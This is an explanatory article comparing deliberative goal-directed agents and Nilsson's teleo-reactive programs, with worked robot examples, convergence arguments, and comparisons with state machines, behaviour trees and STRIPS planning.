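# Deliberative Goal-Directed Agents and Teleo-Reactive Goal-Oriented Agents

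## What is the difference between the two kinds of agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a computer system that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. A deliberative goal-directed agent has a description of the state it must bring about and uses it to work out what to do. A teleo-reactive goal-oriented agent instead follows rules that link current conditions to actions. Its designer has arranged the rules so that following them normally leads to the desired state, and the agent does not reason about that state.

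In his textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Michael Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there on its own to fulfil its designers' purposes. This definition includes a thermostat, which senses whether the room is too cold and switches the heating on or off. The repeated cycle of sensing and choosing the next action is called a control loop. Every agent has at best partial control over its environment, so its actions can fail. For example, switching on the heating usually warms the room, but may do nothing if someone has left the door open.

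In the simplest case, a goal is a state of affairs that the agent has to bring about, such as a robot's gripper holding a bar. Some agents store their goals and their information about the world as symbolic representations, which are structures of symbols that stand for facts and that a program can manipulate by rule. In one of Wooldridge's examples, an agent's database contains the formula Open(valve221), which means that valve 221 is open. The formula may be false, because a sensor can fail or the information can go out of date, but the program can still combine it with other formulas to derive new ones. Deliberation means choosing goals or actions by this kind of reasoning, using a symbolic model of the world and of the effects of actions.

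The standard definition comes from *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field. The survey defines a deliberative agent as one that contains an "explicitly represented, symbolic model of the world" and makes decisions through logical, or at least roughly logical, reasoning. A reactive architecture has no central symbolic model of the world and uses no complex symbolic reasoning.

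### One task, two robots

The contrast is easiest to see in a single task. In his 1994 paper *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, which set out the teleo-reactive design, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson describes a simulated robot in a two-dimensional world. The robot has to go to a bar marked A and grab it. It can rotate, move forward and close its gripper. It can sense whether it is holding the bar, whether it is facing the bar, and whether it is in the right place to reach it.

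Suppose first that the robot plans. It stores the goal "holding bar A" as a statement, along with descriptions of the present situation and of each action it can take. Each action's description lists the conditions that must hold before the action and those that will hold after it. The planner looks for an action whose result matches the goal and finds grabbing. Grabbing requires that the robot stand at the centre of the bar and face it. Neither is true yet, so these conditions become new goals. The planner repeats this process until it reaches actions that the robot can take immediately. The result is a sequence: rotate towards the line that runs out from the middle of the bar, move to that line, rotate to face the bar, move up to it, and grab it. The robot then carries out the sequence.

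Nilsson's own robot has no such statement to plan from. It runs a teleo-reactive (T-R) program. *Designing teleo-reactive programs* (Broda and Hogger, 2003) describes such a program as a sequence of conditions and actions that lets a robot achieve a pre-defined goal under normal circumstances. The first condition is that the robot is already grabbing the bar, and its action is to do nothing. The rules below it cover the cases in which the robot is not yet holding the bar, and each of their actions normally makes a condition higher in the list true. The robot keeps checking the conditions and always acts on the first one that holds, so it stops changing the world once it has the bar.

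If nothing goes wrong, the two robots may make exactly the same movements. If another robot then knocks the bar out of the gripper, the T-R robot's first condition becomes false, a lower rule takes over, and the robot starts fetching the bar again. The planning robot has finished its sequence, so it stands idle unless its designer has also given it a way to check the world against the plan and replan. If the other robot instead hands over bar A halfway through, the T-R robot stops at once, while the planner, without that check, continues with steps that are no longer needed.

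The two agents also differ in what they need for a new task. If the new goal is to leave bar A against a wall, the planner can use the action descriptions it already has, provided they cover what pushing or releasing a bar does. The T-R robot needs a different program, because this is a new kind of end state and someone or something has to write new rules for it. Some new tasks do not require a new program, because Nilsson's programs take parameters. For example, a single program can send a robot to any location that a user or a higher-level program supplies.

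The chain of reasoning from the goal back to the first step is much the same for both agents. Nilsson notes that a programmer writing a T-R program ordinarily works backward from the goal condition, asking at each stage what would have to be true for some action to achieve the condition above. A planner of the kind just described does this reasoning while the agent is running, whereas the T-R programmer does it beforehand and puts the result in the robot.

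### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers disagree on what to call these designs, and the disagreement affects which systems count as having goals. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2011) distinguishes "goal-directed" from merely "goal-oriented" behaviour. He calls agents that only respond to stimuli goal-oriented, since their behaviour serves an end but they have no internal representation of it. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) reserves the word "goal" for an objective that is represented inside the agent and regulates what it does, and uses "function" for an end that behaviour serves without such a representation.

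Computer scientists who work on T-R programs often use these terms the other way around. *Reasoning about Goal-Directed Real-Time Teleo-Reactive Programs* (Dongol, Hayes and Robinson, 2014) defines goal-directed agents as agents that progress towards a main goal by achieving intermediate subgoals. Its example is a robot that carries cans from a table to a depot. If a conveyor belt takes the can away from the depot, the robot starts searching for another. The robot runs a T-R program throughout, but it counts as goal-directed because the definition requires progress through subgoals and doesn't specify how the agent stores its goal or whether it reasons about it.

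Some uses of "goal-directed" are broader still. For Wooldridge, even an ordinary procedure written in a language such as Pascal or Java produces goal-directed behaviour, and the goal is the effect its author intends. In the philosophy of biology, Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* treats goals as transient attractors, states towards which a system tends for a time as sensing and moving continuously interact. As a result, the same robot is classed as goal-directed in some of these literatures and goal-oriented in others.

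From here on, a goal-directed agent is one that represents its goal explicitly and uses that representation to choose what to do. A goal-oriented agent behaves in a way that tends towards an end state, but does not reason about that state. These definitions are close to Castelfranchi's usage, and they make the can-carrying robot goal-oriented, regardless of the paper's title. T-R programs are still a hard case between the two, because the first condition of a T-R program describes the goal.

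The word "reactive" can also mislead. The robots in Nilsson's experiments keep a model of their surroundings, built from past and present sensor readings, and their rules test conditions on that model. On a strict reading of Wooldridge and Jennings's definition, a T-R robot may therefore not count as reactive if its model is central and symbolic enough. That would not make it deliberative, because a robot can have a model of the world without reasoning about a goal. The two robots in the bar example differ in whether they do that reasoning. The name "teleo-reactive" combines the Greek word for an end or goal with the idea of responding to changing circumstances.

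### From Shakey to the 1990s

In lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge dates agents that reason with symbols from 1956, reactive agents from 1985 and hybrids of the two from 1990, with work on all three continuing. Shakey, a mobile robot built at SRI, a research institute in California, came to represent the first kind. STRIPS, the best-known early planner, followed in 1971. Richard Fikes and Nilsson wrote it, and like the first robot described above, it matched the results of actions against the desired goal.

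Shakey was not purely deliberative, however. Clark, Dongol and Robinson (2019), in *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*, call it the first cognitive robot and trace T-R programs back to it. Nilsson explains that Shakey's intermediate-level actions were sets of condition-action rules, very much like T-R programs, and that STRIPS could store a finished plan in a triangle table, which listed the conditions under which each remaining part of the plan would still work. The program that executed the plan looked up the most advanced step whose conditions held, so it could skip steps or return to earlier ones. The main difference from T-R programs was that Shakey did not respond continuously to its environment.

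Wooldridge and Jennings report that the STRIPS planner proved ineffective on problems of even moderate complexity, and that researchers in the 1970s put much effort into better methods, such as planning at several levels of detail. They take theoretical results that David Chapman published in 1987 to indicate that even the refined methods would be unusable when time is short. Two older problems also remained unsolved: how to turn the output of a camera or other sensor into an accurate symbolic description quickly enough for the description to be useful, and how to represent complicated real things in symbols and reason about them in time.

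The common problem was the time that reasoning takes. Wooldridge notes that an agent may prove that an action is the best one for the situation in which it began to reason, but if the world has changed by the time the proof is complete, the action may be far from the best. In logics as rich as the ones researchers had hoped to use, the search for a proof may never end.

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further and objected to the central world model itself, so faster planning would not have answered his objection. Wooldridge and Jennings summarise his position in three theses, that intelligent behaviour is possible without explicit symbolic representations, that it is possible without explicit abstract reasoning, and that intelligence is an emergent property of certain complex systems. Brooks held that real intelligence requires a body in the world, so a disembodied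 system such as a theorem prover lacks it.

He built robots to support this claim. In his subsumption architecture, a robot's control system consists of layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensor input to action with little processing in between. One behaviour might avoid obstacles while another explores. Several can be triggered at once, and a fixed order of priority determines which controls the robot. In Wooldridge's presentation, the lower, more basic layers take priority, so avoiding a collision comes before exploring. Choosing an action takes very little computation, and a designer can build the choice into hardware so that the decision time is constant.

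Brooks's robots made his case stronger than his theses alone would have. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, he showed them doing tasks that would have been impressive for a symbolic system. In his first two theses, Brooks claimed only that intelligent behaviour *can* arise without symbolic models and reasoning. A working robot is good evidence for this, as far as its own tasks go, but much weaker evidence that nothing would ever need a model or a plan. Chapman and Philip Agre came to similar doubts through the theory of planning. Agre had observed that most everyday activity is routine and calls for little new reasoning, and the two built a system that played a video game on that principle.

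Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents were designed to keep symbolic reasoning but reduce the computation it needs. In 1988 Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack described an architecture in which the agent holds explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and uses its existing intentions to filter the options it considers. The agent therefore does not have to weigh every possible course of action each time something changes.

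Nilsson started instead from control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots. He combined its continuous feedback with familiar programming features, such as parameters and programs that call other programs. Unlike some behaviour-based researchers, he wanted his programs to respond to stored models as well as to immediate sensor input. Like the BDI researchers, he was concerned with how an agent can keep pursuing a goal while the world changes.

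Three properties matter most when choosing between the two designs. Flexibility is the range of goals and situations an agent can handle without a programmer's help. Predictability is how well someone who knows the program can tell in advance what the agent will do and how soon. Ease of verification is how little work it takes to prove that the agent reaches its goal or never enters a forbidden state. Such a proof holds only under assumptions about the environment. Nilsson acknowledged this limit for his own programs, noting that some environments might make it impossible for any agent to achieve its goal.

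## How does a teleo-reactive program reach its goal?

A teleo-reactive program is a list of rules in a fixed order. Nilsson writes it as

$$K_1 \rightarrow a_1, \quad K_2 \rightarrow a_2, \quad \dots, \quad K_m \rightarrow a_m$$

where each $K_i$ is a condition and each $a_i$ is an action. The conditions refer to the robot's sensor readings and to its stored model of the world. The actions change the world or the model. As in the bar example, $K_1$ is the goal, $a_1$ is the null action, and the robot always acts on the first rule whose condition holds.

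AI researchers had used lists of condition-action rules in production systems long before 1994. T-R programs differ from these by allowing durative actions, which have no built-in end. "Move forward one metre" is a discrete action, so a robot can finish it before looking for the next rule. "Move" is a durative action that drives the robot ahead for as long as its rule is the first whose condition holds. The robot therefore has to keep evaluating the conditions while it moves, and it changes its action as soon as a different rule becomes the first whose condition holds.

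Nilsson took this idea from control engineers, who tend to think in terms of electrical circuits. A circuit's output follows its input at every moment, whereas a conventional program reads, computes and writes in separate steps. Under what Nilsson calls circuit semantics, running a T-R program amounts to building a circuit that takes in the values of the conditions and switches on exactly one action. The circuit doesn't have to be physical. In his own simulations, Nilsson wrote the rules as a conditional statement in Lisp and broke "move" into very small steps, rerunning the whole statement after each one. A programmer can ignore the gaps between steps if events in the environment are slow compared with the computation, and Nilsson recommends T-R programs only for such applications.

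An action can also be another T-R program. In conventional programming, a program that calls another stops until the called program returns control. If the called program meets circumstances its programmer did not foresee, the calling program can intervene only through an explicitly provided interrupt. In a T-R hierarchy, the robot continuously evaluates all conditions at all levels. *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture* (Nilsson, 2001) states that the robot acts on the highest true condition in the highest program on the stack of called programs. A called program therefore runs only while the rule that called it remains the first true rule in the calling program's list.

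### The regression property

The program for grabbing bar A has six rules. In the table, "midline" means the line that crosses the middle of the bar at a right angle.

| Rule | Condition | Action | Normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is holding the bar | Do nothing | The goal already holds |
| 2 | The robot is within reach of the bar's centre and facing the bar | Grab | Condition 1 |
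| 3 | The robot is on the midline and facing the bar | Move | Condition 2 |
| 4 | The robot is on the midline | Rotate | Condition 3 |
| 5 | The robot is facing a part of the midline from which it could approach the bar | Move | Condition 4 |
| 6 | Always true | Rotate | Condition 5 |

Here each action normally brings about the condition directly above it. Nilsson's general requirement, which he calls the regression property, is looser, since an action may bring about any condition higher in the list. More precisely, for every rule $i$ below the first, there is some $j < i$ such that $K_i$ is the weakest condition under which performing $a_i$ continuously will, in ordinary circumstances, eventually achieve $K_j$. "Weakest" means least demanding, so $K_i$ should hold wherever the action would work.

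Nilsson warns against overly restrictive conditions because the action that a condition is supposed to sustain is likely to make it false. Suppose a programmer changed rule 3 so that it applied only when the robot was at least a metre from the bar, and the gripper's reach was shorter than that. Moving towards the bar would then make the condition false before the bar was within reach. Rule 4 would take over, because the robot would still be on the midline, and the robot would turn on the spot indefinitely.

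A program also needs a rule for every situation. It is complete if $K_1 \lor K_2 \lor \dots \lor K_m$ is a tautology, meaning that at least one condition always holds. A programmer can guarantee this by making the last condition always true, as in rule 6. A T-R program is universal if it is complete and has the regression property.

The catch-all rule makes completeness easy but regression harder, because its action must eventually satisfy the condition of a higher rule from every situation the other rules do not cover. Rotating does this in open space, since a robot that keeps turning will eventually face the midline. If rule 6's action were to wait, the program would still be complete, but the robot might wait forever.

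### Why a universal program reaches its goal

Nilsson says it is easy to see that a universal program always achieves its goal if there are no errors in sensing or execution, but he does not write out the short argument for this.

Let $i$ be the number of the first rule whose condition holds. Such a rule always exists because the program is complete. If $i = 1$, the robot has reached its goal. Otherwise, it performs $a_i$. $K_i$ ordinarily stays true during the action, which Nilsson's 2001 paper derives from the requirement that $K_i$ be the weakest suitable condition. By the regression property, the action eventually makes some $K_j$ true with $j < i$, so the number of the first true rule falls by at least one with each change of rule. That number starts no higher than $m$, so it reaches 1 after at most $m - 1$ changes. The bar program needs at most five.

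The argument assumes that the robot's conditions match the facts, that each action has its normal effect, and that nothing else changes the world in a way that moves the robot back down the list. It also assumes that the computation is fast enough for the robot to act on a condition before it goes out of date. Even then, the argument limits only the number of rule changes, because "eventually" sets no limit on how long any one action takes.

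Real robots do not always meet these assumptions, so Nilsson also makes a weaker claim. A universal program will ultimately achieve its goal as long as the environment does not too often prevent actions from having their normal effects. Occasional setbacks only delay it. He does not define "too often", but remarks that a probabilistic analysis is possible.

A very simple analysis gives some idea of the delays. Suppose each action succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and every failure sends the robot back to the bottom of the list. The robot then needs $n$ successes in a row, where $n$ is the number of rules below the goal, and the expected number of attempts is

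$$\frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p}.$$

With five rules below the goal and $p = 0.9$, the robot needs about seven attempts on average, compared with five if nothing goes wrong. With $p = 0.5$, it needs 62. The robot still reaches the goal with probability 1 if $p$ is above zero, but the average number of attempts grows steeply as the list gets longer or the actions become less reliable.

Failed grabs may not be independent of each other. If the gripper is broken, every grab fails. The robot stays in front of the bar, condition 2 stays true, and the robot keeps trying to grab because none of the six rules counts failed attempts. The regression property does not prevent this, because it concerns an action's normal effect, and grabbing with a broken gripper does not have that effect. A programmer who foresees the problem can add a condition for it.

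A program may also have more than one route to its goal. Nilsson represents such programs as trees, with the goal at the root and each action on a branch that leads towards it. An automatic planner can also produce these trees. The robot finds the true condition closest to the root, or the one with the lowest estimated cost of reaching the goal, and performs the action on its branch. Nilsson accepts that the robot may appear to jump erratically between routes, but argues that each successful action still brings it closer to its goal if the tree has the regression property and the cost estimate is reasonable.

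### A normal run, a setback and a lucky accident

Suppose the robot starts well away from the midline, facing a wall. None of the first five conditions holds, so rule 6 makes it rotate. When it faces a suitable part of the midline, rule 5 becomes the first rule whose condition is true, and the robot drives forward. When it reaches the midline, rule 4 makes it rotate until it faces the bar. Rule 3 then drives it towards the bar, and once the bar's centre is within reach, rule 2 closes the gripper. Condition 1 is now true, so the robot stops.

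Even in an undisturbed run, the rule number may sometimes rise, although in the strict argument it only falls. If the robot's heading is slightly off, the angle between its heading and the direction of the bar grows as it gets closer, so condition 3 can become false on the way. The robot then goes back from rule 3 to rule 4, turns to face the bar again and carries on, and the rule number falls again. The robot is nearer to the bar each time this happens, so it still makes progress, even though the rule numbers don't reflect it.

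If another robot drags the bar to one side while the first is approaching it under rule 3, the midline moves with the bar and the first robot is no longer on it. Conditions 3 and 4 become false, even if the robot is facing the bar. It goes back to rule 5 if it is facing a suitable part of the new midline, and otherwise to rule 6. The program has no special rule for a bar that has moved, and the robot handles the disturbance as it would a new starting position.

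The robot can also benefit from an accident. Suppose it is still turning under rule 6 when another robot pushes the bar right in front of its gripper. Condition 2 becomes true, and the robot grabs the bar without first driving to the old midline. *Overview of the TeleoR language*, a guide to a later language based on T-R programs, describes this pattern as skipping actions when others help and redoing them when others hinder.

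When a condition depends on a measurement, a reading near the threshold can make the program switch rapidly between actions. For example, a robot at the edge of the midline might alternate between driving and rotating as its position reading fluctuates. Engineers call this hunting. Nilsson assumes that his conditions have some hysteresis, meaning that a condition that has become true stays true until the reading has moved some distance past the threshold. This reduces the switching. It also gives the condition a small memory, because the same reading can count as "on the midline" or "off the midline" depending on earlier readings.

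### Goals that change during the run

The bar program has one fixed goal. In Nilsson's *goto* program, which can send a robot to any location, the goal depends on a variable called *loc*:

```
goto(loc)
  the robot is at loc          →  do nothing
  the robot is facing loc      →  move
  always true                  →  rotate
```

The robot keeps computing its own position and heading, and from these the direction of *loc*. The value of *loc* can change while the program is running. If *loc* is the position of a moving cart, for example, the robot turns and follows the cart without anyone restarting or editing the program. However, the goal-reaching argument no longer applies directly, because the condition the action is meant to achieve keeps changing. If the cart is faster than the robot, the robot may follow every rule correctly and never reach it.

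*Goto* takes no account of obstacles. For these, Nilsson wrote a second program that calls both *goto* and itself:

```
amble(loc)
  the robot is at loc             →  do nothing
  the straight path to loc is clear  →  goto(loc)
  always true                     →  amble(a point beside the obstacle)
```

Suppose a crate blocks the robot's path to its destination L. The third rule then calls *amble* again with a new destination, a point N to the side of the crate. The path to N is clear, so this second *amble* calls *goto(N)*, and the robot starts to turn and drive. Three programs are now active, and the robot evaluates the conditions of all of them. Once it has driven far enough to have a clear path to L, the condition of the second rule in the first *amble* becomes true. That rule takes control, and the robot heads straight for L, possibly without reaching N. The same thing happens if someone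 takes the crate away.

This looks a little like planning, since the robot goes to one place to get to another. Much of the intelligence is in the function that picks N, which Nilsson treats as part of the robot's perception. He assumes that the function returns a point from which the robot can get around the obstacle, and the third rule has the regression property only if this assumption holds. A function that sent the robot first to the left of a wall and then to the right could keep it going back and forth forever. Nilsson also doesn't claim that *amble* finds the shortest path.

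Recursion can also put a task's steps in order. In his 2001 paper, Nilsson describes *maketower*, a program that stacks blocks in any order the user specifies. To build a tower with A on B on C, it first checks whether the tower exists, then whether B already stands on C with nothing on top. If not, it calls itself to build the smaller tower of B and C, which may require another call for C alone.

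In Nilsson's illustration, C is on top of A, B is on the table, and the robot hand is holding a fourth block, D. The innermost call requires C to be on the table, but the hand is full, so it puts D down first. It then moves C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The robot doesn't plan this sequence in advance. The first true conditions at each moment determine the next step, so if someone knocks B off halfway through, the hand goes back to fetch it.

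Nilsson reports that the program can build any single tower without search, in time that grows only polynomially with the tower's height. But building several towers at once is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The picking-up and putting-down actions in this example are not durative, since each runs until it succeeds or fails.

Variables also keep T-R programs small. Rodney Brooks, Leslie Kaelbling and others had built systems that turned a robot's rules into circuitry before the robot started, so the circuitry had to cover everything that might come up in any run. A T-R program creates only the circuitry it needs for the values it has received. One three-line *goto* covers every location, which is how a universal program can also be compact. (Universal plans, an earlier idea that Nilsson compares with his own, also specify an action for every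 situation, and critics have attacked them over their size.)

### Trials on simulated and real robots

Nilsson tried the design in a simulated two-dimensional world called Botworld, where robots pick up bars and join them into structures such as triangles. Several robots can share the space, so the world can change unexpectedly. The robots worked whenever their goal was not met and were otherwise idle. If another robot completed part of a structure, they continued from there.

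A separate part of the system kept each robot's model of its surroundings up to date. Nilsson advises caution if the T-R program's actions also write to the model directly. The program would then react to its own output and, like any system with positive feedback, could become unstable.

The physical trials used a mobile robot from Nomadic Technologies with a ring of 16 infrared sensors and another of 16 sonar sensors. A Macintosh II computer controlled it by radio. The robot performed simple tasks in an office building, such as following a wall or a corridor. The programmers first debugged the programs on a simulator and had to change very little for the robot. Nilsson reports that the robot kept going despite occasional extreme errors in its distance readings, people walking through the corridors and deliberate attempts to confuse it.

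Nilsson calls these experiments preliminary, and they are demonstrations more than tests. He gives no success rates or completion times, and he did not run a planner or any other controller on the same tasks. The trials are good evidence that a T-R program can control a real robot with poor sensors, but they offer little evidence about whether a different design would have done better.

### Limits that Nilsson names

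Nilsson considers computation the major limitation. A T-R program keeps evaluating all its conditions, although most are either irrelevant to the current situation or easy to predict. He describes this as trading computing time for ease of programming, and expects it to be worthwhile only in some applications, including the middle level of robot control, between overall goal-setting and the control of individual motors. How much the computation matters depends on the conditions, since checking whether a gripper is closed takes almost none, while checking whether a path is clear may require processing camera images repeatedly.

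Robustness also makes mistakes harder to notice. A bar program that often turned the robot the long way round would still end with the bar in the gripper, so a programmer watching it could easily miss the fault. Nilsson found that T-R programs can work rather well before they are fully debugged, and that the remaining errors may cause harm only when a higher-level program calls the faulty one, by which point they are harder to find.

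The formalism covers only goals of achievement, which are states for the robot to bring about. Nilsson leaves open how a program might continuously avoid some condition while pursuing another, or how it should handle conflicting goals with different priorities. A programmer can add a rule that makes the robot back away from a staircase when it gets too close. But that rule applies only once the robot is too close, and the regression property doesn't restrict what the actions lower in the list do on the way to the goal. Nilsson also raises the question of proof, suggesting that a program with a model of the effects of actions could at least check the regression property. Later researchers proved much more.

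### Comparison with state machines

Robot programmers have often used finite state machines for the same kind of job. A finite state machine has a set of states, each with its own action, and a set of permitted transitions between them. It is in exactly one state at a time. When an input triggers a transition, the machine moves to another state and starts that state's action.

A state machine for the bar task could have six states, one for each rule. In the simplest version, five transitions link them in a chain from the first rotation to the finished grab. That version fails if someone moves the bar during the approach, because there is no transition back. Since other robots might move the bar anywhere at any time, a machine that responds as the T-R program does may need a transition from every state to every other one. That is $n(n-1)$ transitions for $n$ states, or 30 for six. A seventh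 state could add as many as 12 more.

Colledanchise and Ögren, in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), regard this as the main drawback of state machines, which they otherwise describe as intuitive and easy to implement. A programmer who adds or removes a state may have to re-examine many transitions. Grouping states into larger superstates reduces the number of transitions, but if the robot must be able to switch freely within a group, that group still needs all its connections. Two transitions out of the same state can also become possible between one check and the next, so the programmer has to make sure that their conditions never overlap.

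The T-R list needs none of these transitions because it stores no current state. Each time, the robot checks the conditions again and follows the first rule in the list whose condition is true, even if later conditions are also true. In Nilsson's Lisp version, the chain of called programs also restarts from the top after every small step.

The rules still depend on each other, however, because their order matters. Rule 4's written condition is just "on the midline", but the rule applies only when the three conditions above it are false. Adding a rule near the top can therefore change when every rule below it takes effect. A programmer writes one line where a state machine might need a dozen transitions, but still has to think about where to put it.

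Storing no state also limits what a program can do. Suppose a robot must ring a bell once and then sweep the floor, but its sensor readings are the same before and after the ring. A program that looks only at current readings will choose the same action both times, so the robot will either ring the bell repeatedly or never ring it. A state machine can do this task with two states, "ringing" and "sweeping".

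### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees evaluate conditions repeatedly, as T-R programs do, but arrange the conditions and actions in a tree. At short intervals, a signal called a tick starts at the root and passes down through the branches from left to right. Each part of the tree that receives a tick returns success, failure or running. A condition returns success if it is true and failure if it is false. An action returns running while it is under way.

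The two main kinds of branching node are Sequence and Fallback. A Sequence ticks its children in order until one returns failure or running, so it succeeds only if all of them succeed. A Fallback ticks its children in order until one returns success or running, so it fails only if all of them fail.

These nodes are enough to build any T-R list. Each rule $K_i \rightarrow a_i$ becomes a Sequence containing the condition followed by the action, and a Fallback holds all the Sequences in the same order as the rules. If $K_1$ is false, the first Sequence fails and the Fallback moves on to the second. The tick reaches the action in the first Sequence whose condition is true. As long as that action returns running, the Fallback doesn't move on to later Sequences, so the tree selects the same action as the list. This construction is one way to understand Colledanchise and Ögren's claim that behaviour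 trees generalise the T-R approach.

A behaviour tree and a T-R list can behave differently when an action returns failure. In a behaviour tree, the Sequence then fails and the Fallback tries its next child, which might be another way to do the job. A programmer can use this to handle the broken gripper, provided that the grabbing action can return failure. In a bare T-R list, an action cannot return a result to the list, so the programmer needs a condition that detects the fault.

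Return values also make it easier to build a large program out of small ones. In one of the book's examples, a robot must put a green cube in a goal area. The first tree checks whether the cube is already there. If not, it checks that the robot is holding the cube and is close to the area, and then has the robot place it. The programmer then replaces the check "holding the cube" with a small tree that picks up the cube, and the check "close to the area" with one that drives there. The rest of the tree stays the same, because every subtree returns the same three values as a single condition or action. The programmer works backward from the goal, as in a T-R program.

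*On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification (2020)* defines a family of generalised trees, the *k*-BTs, in which T-R programs are equivalent to the 1-BTs and ordinary behaviour trees are the 2-BTs.

### What each design can express

A more general structure might be expected to produce behaviour that a T-R list cannot. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, found that on one reasonable definition it does not. They treat a controller as a function that takes the whole history of inputs so far, $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n$, and returns an action. They call the controller reactive if only the latest input matters:

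$$f(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n) = r(x_n).$$

One design is more expressive than another if it can produce all the same functions and some others. The inputs and actions are fixed across the comparison, so a programmer cannot make a design count as more expressive by inventing a new condition.

By this measure, T-R programs, behaviour trees and decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions that end in actions) are equally expressive, because each can produce every reactive controller and nothing else. A T-R program can reproduce any reactive controller by using one rule for each possible input, with the action that the controller would choose. State machines are strictly more expressive because their current state can depend on earlier inputs, as in the bell example.

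The result concerns what is possible in principle and does not address convenience. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 possible inputs, so the list in the proof could have 1,024 rules. Biggar and colleagues do not expect a list built this way to be more readable than the original program. Behaviour trees may well be easier to write and reuse than T-R lists, even though they cannot produce any additional behaviour.

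The ranking changes if the controllers can use an auxiliary variable, which is memory that actions can write to and conditions can read, because all the designs are then as expressive as a state machine. The behaviour tree in the proof stores the machine's current state in the variable, checks it on every tick, and updates it whenever the machine would make a transition. Colledanchise and Ögren's statement that state machines and behaviour trees can each describe whatever the other can is therefore correct only if the trees have this kind of memory.

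Some behaviour trees are an intermediate case because they have special nodes that remember which of their children have already succeeded. Colledanchise and Ögren treat these nodes as shorthand, since a programmer can replace them with auxiliary conditions. But Biggar and colleagues show that when no other memory is available, the nodes let a tree express more than it otherwise could, though still less than a state machine.

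Nilsson's own programs do not fully fit the weaker group. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations (2020)* treats T-R programs only as plain lists, but points out that his original conditions and actions could take arguments. His actions can also change the robot's model, and his conditions can test it. In the 2001 paper, Nilsson notes that an architecture that can read and write memory is a perfectly general computer. The T-R robot can therefore ring its bell only once if it records having done so.

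That record brings back some of the problems the list had avoided. A robot that senses whether it is holding the bar will notice when it drops the bar, but one that relies on a stored note that the bar was collected may not. The program also becomes harder to follow. Biggar and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies if a region is unexplored, which depends on where the robot has been, and the program's structure does not show this. They support the claim about readability with examples and do not measure how well programmers understand each design. Where a robot does need to remember its mode, they suggest that it may be clearer to let a small state machine control the mode and give each mode its own behaviour tree.

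## How does a deliberative agent reason about its goals?

Unlike a T-R robot, a deliberative agent works out how to reach its goal while it is running, so it needs the goal in a form that a program can reason with.

### The bar task as a plan

The STRIPS planner stores its goal as a formula of first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note from before the program was finished, give the example of a robot that has to push a box to place $b$. Its goal is

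$$\exists u\,(\mathrm{BOX}(u) \land \mathrm{AT}(u, b)),$$

which means that some object $u$ is a box and is at $b$. Any box will do, since the formula does not name one.

A second set of formulas, the world model, describes the present situation. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, checks whether the goal follows from the world model. If it does, the robot has nothing to do. Otherwise, the planner looks for a series of actions that would change the model into one from which the goal follows.

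For each action, the planner has a list of preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take the action, and two lists of effects. The add list contains the formulas that the action makes true, and the delete list contains those that may no longer be true afterwards. The planner assumes that every other formula stays as it was.

That assumption saves a lot of work. An earlier system by Cordell Green did all its reasoning inside a theorem prover, so it needed special axioms for the relations that each action left unchanged. After every movement of the robot, it might have to prove again that a box was still in the same place. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an action does not change. Under the STRIPS convention, the planner relies on the lists being correct. If driving also drags a cable across the floor and neither list mentions the cable, the model is wrong from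 then on.

Four action descriptions are enough for a simple version of the bar task. *S* is the robot's starting point and *M* is a point on the bar's midline.

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn(*y*) | None | Facing(*y*) | Facing anything else |
| drive(*x*, *y*) | At(*x*), Facing(*y*) | At(*y*) | At(*x*), Facing(*y*) |
| approach(A) | At(*M*), Facing(A) | InReach(A) | At(*M*) |
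| grab(A) | InReach(A), Facing(A), GripperEmpty | Holding(A) | GripperEmpty |

At the start, the model contains At(*S*) and GripperEmpty, and the goal is Holding(A). STRIPS takes its search strategy from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. At each step back from the goal, it looks for an action that would reduce the difference between the model and what it needs. If the theorem prover fails to derive a goal, the planner takes what is left of the unfinished proof as the difference. In the bar task, the search runs as follows:

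1. Holding(A) does not follow from the model. Grabbing would add it, but requires InReach(A) and Facing(A).
2. Approaching the bar would add InReach(A), but requires At(*M*) and Facing(A).
3. Driving from *S* to *M* would add At(*M*), but requires Facing(*M*).
4. Turning towards *M* would add Facing(*M*) and has no preconditions.

The planner can now work forward. It applies turn(*M*) and drive(*S*, *M*) to the model, which then contains At(*M*) and GripperEmpty. Facing(A) is still missing, so the planner adds turn(A). It can then apply approach(A) and grab(A), and the finished plan is

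$$\text{turn}(M),\ \text{drive}(S, M),\ \text{turn}(A),\ \text{approach}(A),\ \text{grab}(A).$$

The delete lists affect the order of the actions. The last two actions both require Facing(A), but the robot has to face *M* to drive there, and turning towards *M* deletes Facing(A). If the planner had achieved Facing(A) first, it would have found the formula missing from its model after that turn and had to add a second turn towards the bar.

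Nilsson and Fikes separate the operators, which the planner applies to world models, from the routines that make the robot turn or drive. The planner does all its reasoning about the goal with the operators, before any routine runs, so the robot is still at *S* when the plan is complete.

### Plans that limit further planning

The plan works only if the world stays as the model describes it until the gripper closes. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) objected in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that planners typically assumed the starting situation would not change while they planned. Some systems could replan when something went wrong, but they made the same assumption while replanning. Decision theory, in which an agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, had a similar problem because comparing options also takes time.

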